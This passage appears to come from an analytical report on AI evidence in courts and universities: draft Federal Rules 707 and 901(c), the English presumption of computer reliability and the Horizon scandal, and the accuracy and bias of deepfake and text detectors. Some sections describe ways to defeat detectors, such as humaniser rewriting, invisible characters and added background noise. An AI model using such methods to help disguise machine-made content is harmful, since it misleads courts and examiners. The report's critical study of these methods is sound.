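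Rule 707 has not become law, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

A smaller change, to Evidence Rule 104, is moving faster. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) invites comments on it and other amendments until February 2027. The new text would state that, unless another rule provides otherwise, proponents must show that the facts making evidence admissible are more likely than not true (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). This would clarify how sure a judge must be, but it would not require a proponent to show that a detector is reliable when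 no expert testifies.

### What the revised draft requires

The revised Rule 707 covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. The proponent would have to show that the output will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

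To show reliability, the proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. Although the rule covers evidence offered without an expert, the committee explains that an expert could satisfy the judge before trial, and the proponent could then show the jury the output alone.

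A note attached to the draft lists matters that judges should usually consider. The second column gives examples for the essay detector.

| Matter in the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represents the relevant population | Does it include essays by students writing in a second language? |
| Whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances | Did testers use coursework of similar length? |
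| What records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output | Did the vendor keep the version that flagged this essay? |
| Whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access | Can researchers get a licence to run it? |
| Whether the opponent has enough information about how and why it works | Did the student receive the threshold and settings? |

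These are sensible questions, but none concerns testing a system on items that someone has deliberately altered to fool it. The rest of the note doesn't mention such tests or such alterations either. Its examples of unreliability are using a system for unintended purposes, analytical errors, bias and a lack of interpretability.

A judge could still raise the issue, because the list isn't exhaustive and a test in which nobody tried to beat the detector may not be "sufficiently similar" to a case in which somebody did. But one detector in Shill and Nandi's experiment flagged 1% of ordinary human writing and 62% after someone added invisible characters, and a proponent could give good answers to every listed question about such a detector. It would help to ask also whether anyone independent has tried to make the system miss guilty items and flag innocent ones, using attacks designed for this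 version.

### Is a new rule needed?

The US Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. Above the Law, a legal news site, likewise argued that the committee was concentrating on a fairly minor problem while courts faced bigger ones.

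The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, telling the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts.

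It is hard to tell how common the problem is by counting court rulings, because if an officer reports a match and the defence lawyer doesn't realise that software produced it, nobody objects and the judge has nothing to rule on. If Rule 702 already applies, saying so explicitly should have little downside, and if judges disagree about whether it applies, some defendants have less protection than others. Both points weaken the argument that a new rule would be redundant. The strongest reason to wait is probably that a badly drafted rule could cover ordinary software or make unreliable evidence easier to admit.

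Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The exemption for simple instruments also caused confusion. In U.S. Courts' *Jan 29 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, one witness who had read the proposal repeatedly was still "at a loss" about what counted as a simple instrument. The revised draft drops that exemption and borrows a federal statute's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The definition clearly includes AI detectors, but it might also include a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's sales.

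The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A party that had never considered offering software output without an expert might see the rule as an invitation to do so. The revised draft reduces this risk by ordinarily requiring an expert, although the jury might never hear from that expert. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The committee suggests in its note that opponents could introduce contrary data or show that the system has given inconsistent results, and that judges could warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable. Opponents would need access to the detector to do much of this.

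Some critics objected to modelling the rule on human experts. A former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that AI output isn't testimony and doesn't express a human opinion. This seems true, but a juror who hears that software classified a recording as fake will probably use that result much like an expert's conclusion. The juror needs to know how often the software is wrong, whether or not its output counts as testimony.

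Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) urged the committee to write separate standards for machines instead of making judges adapt the language of Rule 702. Separate standards could directly address software versions and tests of how a detector performs under attack. The committee was concerned that courts would then apply different rules depending on whether an expert testified about a detector. It could avoid that by using the same requirements in both cases and putting the technical questions in the notes.

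### Treating the output as hearsay

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a different solution, proposed by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Bellin thinks existing rules mostly work when an expert uses AI but leave a gap when a non-expert repeats an AI system's conclusion. A police officer generally couldn't testify that a bystander identified the defendant as the culprit, but no rule squarely prevents the officer from testifying that ChatGPT did. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI.

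An advantage of this approach is that trial lawyers already know the rules. It wouldn't exclude all AI output, because hearsay law has many exceptions. Courts can admit some routine business records and some other statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. An expert can also rely on hearsay to form an opinion if other experts in the field would reasonably do so. An officer's bare report of a face match would probably have to qualify under one of these rules.

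The committee saw a difficulty with hearsay law because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's proposal could still work by excluding AI output by default unless it is trustworthy for other reasons.

The exceptions may be a bigger problem for detectors. A casino whose face-recognition system automatically logs every alert might offer the log as a business record, since it keeps such records routinely. Under the current exception, once the casino shows that it kept the log in the usual way, the opponent has to show that the log is untrustworthy. That could put the burden on the person who knows least about the software's errors. Routine use is also poor evidence of accuracy, as ShotSpotter's unverified alerts showed. Bellin's proposal would probably be safer for detector evidence if the party offering it also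 had to provide validation results before using such an exception.

### Can validation replace an explanation?

The committee recognises in its note that sometimes nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result. It advises judges to find, in most such cases, that the proponent hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But it says the proponent can overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

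Courts have good reason to accept validation instead of an explanation of how a detector works. Researchers can measure how often a method is wrong without understanding how it works, as they have in black-box studies of fingerprint examiners. A convincing explanation can also make an unreliable method seem sound, as it did when the FBI compared the chemical make-up of bullets.

However, a good average result can hide a weakness that an explanation would reveal. Suppose a detector for synthetic voices has learned to treat a lack of background noise as a sign of fakery. It flags 40% of genuine calls from phones that remove background noise and 0.2% of other genuine calls. If 2% of the genuine calls in the study came from noise-removing phones, the overall false positive rate would be about 1%. If the detector also flags 90% of synthetic voices, a flag would seem to have a likelihood ratio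 of about 90. But for someone whose phone removes noise, the true ratio would be 0.9/0.4, or about 2.

An attacker who discovered the weakness could add street noise to a fake recording or remove it from an innocent person's. A larger study of ordinary calls would estimate the 1% more precisely but would not measure the effect of either attack. If an expert could explain that the detector relied on background noise, the defence would know what to check and testers which attacks to try.

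Knowing how a detector works can sometimes support conclusions about items it wasn't tested on. An expert who knows that a watermark detector counts "green" words can calculate how often ordinary text would contain enough of them by chance to be flagged, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. The expert also knows that someone who learned the green list could forge the watermark. If a detector learned its own features from examples, its developers may be unable to calculate the rate of chance matches or explain how someone could forge a positive result.

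Validation can therefore replace much of the explanation when the disputed item resembles those in the study and tampering is unlikely. If someone had both a motive and an opportunity to manipulate the item, the proponent should also have to present tests of plausible attacks or independent evidence that the item is intact. A validation report will rarely be enough without an expert, because someone has to show that the study matches the case.

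### The English presumption

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly. If the opponent produces evidence that it wasn't, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked.

The law used to be stricter in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, advised repealing the section. It thought the requirement was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and cited the view that most computer errors are immediately obvious or come from bad data. Parliament repealed the section, and the presumption applied to criminal cases from 2000.

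Section 69 had been a weak safeguard in some cases. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. Someone who uses a system every day may notice when it crashes but miss a plausible wrong answer.

The repeal took effect while the Post Office was installing Horizon, a computer system that kept its branches' accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran it of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, many of whom pleaded guilty.

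The presumption helped the Post Office because no one had to prove that Horizon was working until a sub-postmaster had evidence of a fault. Sub-postmasters could see the shortfall on their terminals, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which ran the system, held the records of known errors. Without those records, a sub-postmaster could often say little more than that the money hadn't gone missing. Willie Lynch faced a similar problem in Florida, where he had to show that photographs he hadn't seen would help him.

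Even a system that nearly always worked could have produced many false accusations. If, each year, 20 of 10,000 branches had a real theft and a bug created a false shortfall at 10 others, the system would work properly at 99.9% of branches, but a third of the shortfalls it reported would be false. The presumption encourages courts to ask how well the system usually works, when they need to know how often a shortfall like the one in the case is real.

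The presumption doesn't explain every conviction. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, did challenge Horizon at her trial in 2010. Her expert raised possible faults, and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Post Office had not given her defence important information about Horizon's problems. Changing who had to prove that Horizon worked would have helped her only if the Post Office had also disclosed what it knew.

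In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found in a civil case brought by sub-postmasters that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, largely because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more through an Act passed in May 2024.

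Presuming that an AI detector was working properly shows very little about whether a particular flag is correct. Horizon's errors came from bugs, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags innocent people even when it works as its developers intended. The presumption also doesn't rule out tampering with the item before someone ran the detector. English judges can separately consider the reliability of expert opinion, including its margin of uncertainty, but this safeguard is less useful if a witness presents the output as an ordinary computer record.

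Reform has been slow. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose known defects, security audits and records of system changes. If these gave reason to doubt the evidence, that party would have to prove it was reliable. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. One difficulty it raised was separating evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

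That distinction makes sense for a detector, whose score is clearly generated by software. Requiring proof that every phone stored its messages correctly could bring back the burden that led Parliament to repeal section 69. For detectors, a replacement for the presumption should require the party relying on the output to disclose the detector's error rates and known weaknesses, and to show that the software ran without a fault.

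## Proving that a recording was faked

Courts may also need a detector to check other evidence, such as a phone recording that one side calls fake. Both kinds of error can hurt an innocent person, since the detector could miss a faked confession or flag a genuine alibi video as fake.

### What deepfake detectors look for

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has fabricated or altered with AI so that it seems real. Early detectors looked for faults that people had noticed, such as odd blinking or warping around a pasted face. According to *LITE* (2026), a paper on image detection, developers then turned to neural networks that learn the faults from examples, including patterns in fine detail that people can't see. For audio, examiners compare features such as pitch, intonation and speaking rate with those of real speech. For video, *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*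 (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the useful signs were in single frames, though inconsistencies between frames might also reveal a fake.

A new generator may leave different traces from the ones a detector learned. Social networks and messaging apps also compress files by discarding fine detail, which can hide a fake because many of the traces are in that detail. Compression leaves patterns of its own too, which can make a genuine recording look suspicious.

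### Tests outside the laboratory

The detector that Richings and colleagues built had an AUROC above 99.8% on fakes from the same period as its training data, but its detection rate fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later. A fall like that mainly weakens a pass as evidence that a recording is genuine. For example, if a detector's detection rate dropped from 90% to 60% and its false positive rate stayed at 1%, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 9.9 to about 2.5.

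Detectors also do worse on fakes from the internet than on standard research collections. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one detector, DFDT, had an AUROC of about 99% on two controlled collections but 80–81% on WildDeepfake, a set of fakes found online. With an AUROC of 80%, a detector rates the genuine item as more likely to be fake in one of every five pairs of fake and genuine items.

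Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains deepfakes shared on social media during 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUROC on this material, which would reduce even a near-perfect detector to roughly chance. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A system that correctly classified 89% of fakes and 89% of genuine recordings would be only about eight times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine recording (a likelihood ratio of about 8).

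Those figures are out of date because both generators and detectors have changed since 2024, but later tests have still found large gaps. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 high-quality fake images with recent methods. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 60%, and ordinary JPEG compression could make the results significantly worse. These images had never circulated online, but studies of material that had circulated found similar problems. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes, blinded tests of public detection platforms, and a collection of images that had fooled people, on which leading detectors performed close to chance. *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that small deliberate changes to an image can defeat detectors that otherwise perform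 well.

A court therefore can't borrow one general error rate for deepfake detectors, and needs a recent test on similar recordings.

Chatbots are particularly poor at recognising AI-generated video. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 20 videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible watermark and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Even if ChatGPT never called a genuine video fake, it would call a genuine video genuine only about 1.08 times as often as a fake one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.08.

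### How an examiner can investigate

An examiner should start by securing the original file and, if possible, the device that recorded it. Forwarded copies may have lost detail and metadata, the stored information about when and how a file was made. Someone could also have degraded a copy of a genuine recording to make a detector flag it. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered, thinks only examining the source device consistently gives a reliable basis for calling a disputed image genuine. A real photograph usually sits among thousands of others with consistent file names, timestamps and location data. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database and backups contain no trace of it, the screenshot is probably fake.

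The next step is to look for contradictions in the file's history. Such contradictions can be strong evidence of fakery, though an ordinary file transfer can also change a timestamp. Consistent metadata is weaker evidence that a recording is genuine, because a careful forger can edit metadata.

It makes sense to run a detector only after that, and the examiner needs to know how it performs on recordings of the same type and quality. The figures below are made up to show how much this could matter.

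| Material in the validation study | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Ratio of a flag, towards fake | Ratio of a pass, towards genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9.9 |
| Copies sent through a messaging app | 60% | 15% | 4 | 2.1 |

If the disputed recording is a forwarded copy, quoting the first row would greatly overstate the evidence.

The examiner should also look for evidence of the event itself, such as footage from another camera, phone location data, or records placing the supposed speaker elsewhere. Known genuine recordings of the same person are useful for comparison.

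The final report should give likelihood ratios and alternative explanations instead of a bare "86% likely to be fake". If the other evidence suggests a 10% chance that a forwarded recording is fake, a detector flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises that to about 31%, so the recording is still probably genuine. Sometimes the examiner will have to report that they can't tell whether a recording is fake.

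An examiner should also say whether anyone has enhanced the recording. Raising the contrast makes existing detail easier to see, but software that "unblurs" a face may add features that the camera never recorded. Daniel accepts such images as possible leads, but not as evidence of who someone is.

### What a signed record can show

A signed provenance record is meant to make a file's history harder to forge. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes major technology companies. A participating camera calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check whether the file still matches the signature. Participating software can add signed entries when someone edits the file.

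A valid signature is good evidence that nobody has changed the file since the device signed it, provided nobody stole or misused the key. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone could photograph an AI-generated picture on a monitor and the camera would still sign the photograph.

The lack of a signed provenance record is currently very weak evidence that a photograph is fake. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined C2PA or related efforts, but Daniel notes that the vast majority of photographs offered as evidence carry no provenance data. If 2% of genuine photographs and no fakes had signed records, the likelihood ratio in favour of a photograph without one being fake would be only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. If 90% of genuine photographs had them, the ratio would rise to 10. Courts might then distrust people who had old phones or whose apps had removed the record.

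AI companies can also label what their generators produce. As with text watermarks, people can remove or forge some of these labels. A label could mislead a court if someone used an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph.

Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, worries that courts will come to depend on whoever holds a file's history. That seems plausible. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino claimed that a jolt in its surveillance footage showed it was a deepfake. The police and the casino's parent company could produce sworn statements about their recording systems and a forensic analyst's report, and the judge found no evidence of alteration. An individual with one video on a cheap phone would struggle to produce similar evidence.

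### Accepting a fake or rejecting a genuine recording

In a Texas case, a confidential informant gave the federal government false audiovisual material, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The details emerged in court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in January 2026. As Brinsa points out, nobody has established that AI produced the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it.

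In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos in which a supposed witness spoke in a monotone and her mouth didn't match her words. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with another video of the real person and concluded that they were AI-generated. One file's metadata also listed an iPhone 6, which lacked features that the plaintiffs' account of the recording required. Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction. She remained suspicious of other exhibits, but said the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them.

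Judges can't count on future fakes being so obvious. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a paper questioning whether people can reliably make a distinction that the evidence rules require.

The opposite danger is that someone caught on a genuine recording will call it a deepfake. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage a liar gains from this claim the "liar's dividend". It grows as people learn how convincing fakes can be.

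The Canadian Judicial Council has published nonbinding guidance for judges on both dangers. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges shouldn't accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without looking at the evidence. The guidance cites two Ontario decisions from 2025. In *R. v. Medow*, the judge accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* notes that he took judicial notice of the spread of deepfakes, meaning he accepted it as fact without requiring proof. In *R. v. Cheng*, the court agreed that the possibility of manipulation called for care when deciding how much weight to give electronic records.

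The council also warns judges that a camera system's routine use doesn't prove a recording authentic, since someone could have altered the footage afterwards. It considers commercial deepfake detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether a recording is real, especially if the video is high quality. A party that relies on one should have an expert explain its method and error rates. The test results seem to justify this caution.

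New York's highest court was much more suspicious of video in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family case about recordings that appeared to show child sexual abuse. The court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated them. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority noted that forgers often build fakes from real pictures. That is a fair point, because a detail that a forger would copy is about as likely to appear in a fake as in a genuine recording. But the majority also relied on the technical skill of a person who had held the videos. The dissenters objected that a party might now have to hire an expert to rebut an unsupported deepfake claim.

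### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Under current Federal Rule 901, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims. A witness who recognises the voice can be enough. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal court in Virginia accepted a phone recording on that basis, even though one party called it a deepfake. A good voice clone could fool such a witness.

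The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether a recording was faked. It is separate from proposed Rule 707, which concerns the reliability of output that is acknowledged to be AI-generated. The draft rule would work in two steps.

1. The opponent must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item, wholly or partly, with generative AI.
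2. If the opponent does so, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

In the summary of its May 2026 report, the committee wrote that the opponent must prove authenticity at the second step, but the draft rule puts that burden on the proponent. The opponent would normally have to give notice before trial. Testimony from a witness who recognised the voice would not ordinarily be enough to prove authenticity at the second step. An opponent who lost at that step could still argue to the jury that the recording was fake.

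Requiring some evidence of fakery before using a detector also makes its results more reliable, because more of the recordings it tests will be fake. Suppose a detector flags 80% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings, and that fakes make up 1% of all recordings but 30% of those that opponents have some evidence against. A flagged recording would have about a 14% chance of being fake if the detector were used on all recordings, and about an 87% chance if it were used only on those with some evidence against them.

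| Per 1,000 recordings | All recordings | Recordings with some evidence of fakery |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 8 | 240 |
| Fakes missed | 2 | 60 |
| Genuine recordings flagged | About 50 | 35 |
| Share of correct flags | 14% | 87% |

If a court ran every recording through this detector and excluded whatever it flagged, about six of every seven exclusions would be mistakes. A flag alone therefore probably shouldn't satisfy the first step. The judge needs other evidence even in the second column, because the detector misses a fifth of the fakes.

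The second step may be weak because most evidence rules don't bind judges when they decide preliminary questions about admissibility. A judge could therefore consider a detector score that would fail Rule 702 if a party offered it to the jury. The note to the rule could usefully advise judges to ask for validation results anyway.

It is also unclear how hard the first step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how an opponent could satisfy it if deepfakes were undetectable. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, thought it might be fairly easy, since a defendant could simply swear that he wasn't the person in the video. If that were enough, the rule would do little to stop false claims of fakery.

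Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, proposed a list of relevant facts in September 2026. According to Brinsa, the list includes strange metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing original, gaps in custody, sound glitches, the proponent's known use of generative AI, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Most of these concern the file's history or the surrounding facts, so an honest opponent could challenge even a flawless fake, though perhaps only after getting access to the original file or device.

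### Waiting or acting

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges about deepfakes. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it only once. Of the judges who hadn't faced a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into one, and 55% wanted the rules amended. Five of the 15 who had faced one wanted an amendment, but with so few judges the difference could be due to chance.

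The low number is the main argument for waiting. Some committee members also thought that judges could handle deepfakes as they have long handled forgeries, and that criminal penalties would deter people from offering fakes. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court readily upheld the use of a video because the defendant pointed to no evidence that it was fake. Shapiro warned that a special rule might encourage more baseless claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Ed Cheng, a law professor, expects jurors to become more sceptical of recordings as fakes become common, just as they can learn to doubt other evidence.

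But the survey counted only challenges, so a fake that fooled everyone would not appear in it. The committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a reply. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Jurors may adjust as Cheng expects, but greater distrust of all recordings would also make them doubt genuine ones.

The slow pace of rule-making is another reason to start early. In May 2026 the committee estimated that the rule could not take effect before December 2028, even if the judiciary published it that summer. The committee instead kept the draft in reserve and heard from experts in October. Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people couldn't distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material. Anderson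 could be wrong, but the committee would be unwise to rely on better detectors arriving in time.

Publishing the draft for comment seems better than waiting for more cases, mainly because of the second step. Judges can already ask many of the right questions, such as those suggested by the National Center for State Courts, which advises state judges: where a recording came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what corroborates it. But under the current rule, a federal judge who thinks a recording is probably fake may still have to let the jury hear it if a witness identifies the voice.

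## Disciplining students on the word of a text detector

University disciplinary panels don't have to follow courts' rules of evidence, so a panel can fail a student because of a text detector's score even if nobody has shown that the detector works on student essays. Commercial detectors have improved considerably since 2023, but mostly on writing that nobody has tried to disguise.

### How accurate detectors are now

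An AI detector can measure how predictable a text's word choices are and how much that predictability varies, because machine writing tends to be more predictable and more even than human writing. GPTZero works this way, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Pangram and Originality.ai instead train software on many examples of human and machine writing. Turnitin, which many universities already use to check for plagiarism, looks for highly predictable language. Its training data included both AI text and genuine academic writing from Turnitin's archive, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*.

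*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), reports some of the best results for detectors. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write matching versions. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.15% for that kind of writing. A free detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

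Epoch AI tested mid-2026 versions of the same commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 established writers. The table compares these results with those from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which measured false positives on scientific abstracts from 2013–15.

| Study | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | Few |
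| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | Mostly half or more |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | About 5–21% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails* | Pangram | 0% | 3% | Over 96% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | 96% |

The last column varies so much partly because the studies disguised AI text in different ways. Epoch AI asked language models to imitate a particular author after reading five samples. The other two studies used "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Pangram caught nearly all the long passages rewritten by one humaniser, StealthGPT, but almost none of the abstracts rewritten by another, Undetectable AI. A vendor's claim to defeat humanisers therefore means little unless the vendor names the ones it tested. However, nobody checked whether the rewritten abstracts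 kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless to someone trying to cheat.

Older tests were much less favourable. *GenAI Detection Tools, Adversarial Techniques and Implications for Inclusivity in Higher Education* (Perkins, Roe and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on 805 samples and found an average accuracy of 39.5%. Simple edits to disguise the AI text lowered it by 17.4 percentage points. Today's best detectors are clearly better on plain AI text, but evasion is still a serious problem. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) evaluated 13 detectors and found that a mixture of editing methods could get up to 88% of AI text past detection.

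That study also used more than 280,000 real samples of student work. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and computer code. None of the studies in the table used coursework or tested Turnitin. Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its 495 passages may provide little more evidence than 99 independent ones, and zero flags among 99 would be compatible with a false positive rate of 3%.

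The evidence closest to student essays comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which ran GPTZero on application essays for an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Those essays were 250 to 500 words long, so short texts don't always cause false positives.

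Students who use AI only to improve their own drafts are harder to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails*, GPTZero flagged 49% of the recent abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and Pangram flagged 80%. But the prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) describes a test of 81 essays suggesting that Turnitin may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. If so, a university shouldn't use Turnitin's percentage to decide how severely to punish a student.

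### Non-native and autistic writers

The best-known evidence of bias in text detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Schnell recounts that the average fell to 11.6% after the researchers used AI to revise the essays.

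That result doesn't seem to hold for at least one current commercial detector. The admissions study found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. But when Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers wrote before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, so their results don't measure bias.

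In the study, after professional human editors had proofread the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. Paying for permitted help could therefore make a student more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the university uses.

There is less evidence about autistic writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. But the detector dated from 2019, and some of the posts may have been AI-written, so this is weak evidence of bias in the software universities use now.

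### Orion Newby's essay

In autumn 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student in the support programme for autistic students at Adelphi University in New York, wrote a history essay with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported Newby for misconduct.

Newby denied using AI to write the essay. Oelze reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a program that corrects writing but can also generate it. Newby's parents ran the essay through Grammarly's own AI detector and another called ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. The university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, still recorded a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop.

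The next day, Oelze told Newby by email that he had expected Lacombe's office to investigate and reach its own decision, but "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to write back and repeat that AI hadn't written the essay. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who rejected the appeal two days later, saying a group of faculty members had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

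In January 2026 a New York trial judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The judge held in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) that Oelze's email undermined the accusation and left the decision without a rational basis. The university had also broken its own rules. It hadn't let Newby bring an adviser, Lacombe hadn't considered the two favourable detector results, and the same person had both made the decision and heard the appeal.

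New York courts review only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, so the judge didn't rule that Turnitin is unreliable. Adelphi might have won with the same Turnitin score if it had investigated properly. The procedural failures are a stronger reason for the result than the email, which seems weaker evidence of innocence than the ruling suggests because Oelze was objecting to the procedure and didn't say that his accusation was wrong.

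The parents' detector results don't establish innocence either, because someone could try ten detectors and submit only the two most favourable results. But Adelphi relied on one untested score and ignored two others, when it could have asked which detectors the parents had tried and looked for evidence of how accurate each one was.

### What stronger cases looked like

Hingham High School in Massachusetts had much better evidence in *Harris v. Adams* (2024). After Turnitin flagged a student's history project, the teacher checked the document's revision history, which showed about 52 minutes of work, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that didn't exist. The student's parents mainly argued that the school's rules hadn't prohibited AI. A federal judge refused to order the school to raise the grade or clear the student's record while the case continued.

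The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, has also found a university's decision reasonable when the university had evidence beyond a detector's flag. In a case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a student admitted in an interview that AI had helped write a dissertation. The student hadn't declared this on the required form. The university also considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses before giving a mark of zero.

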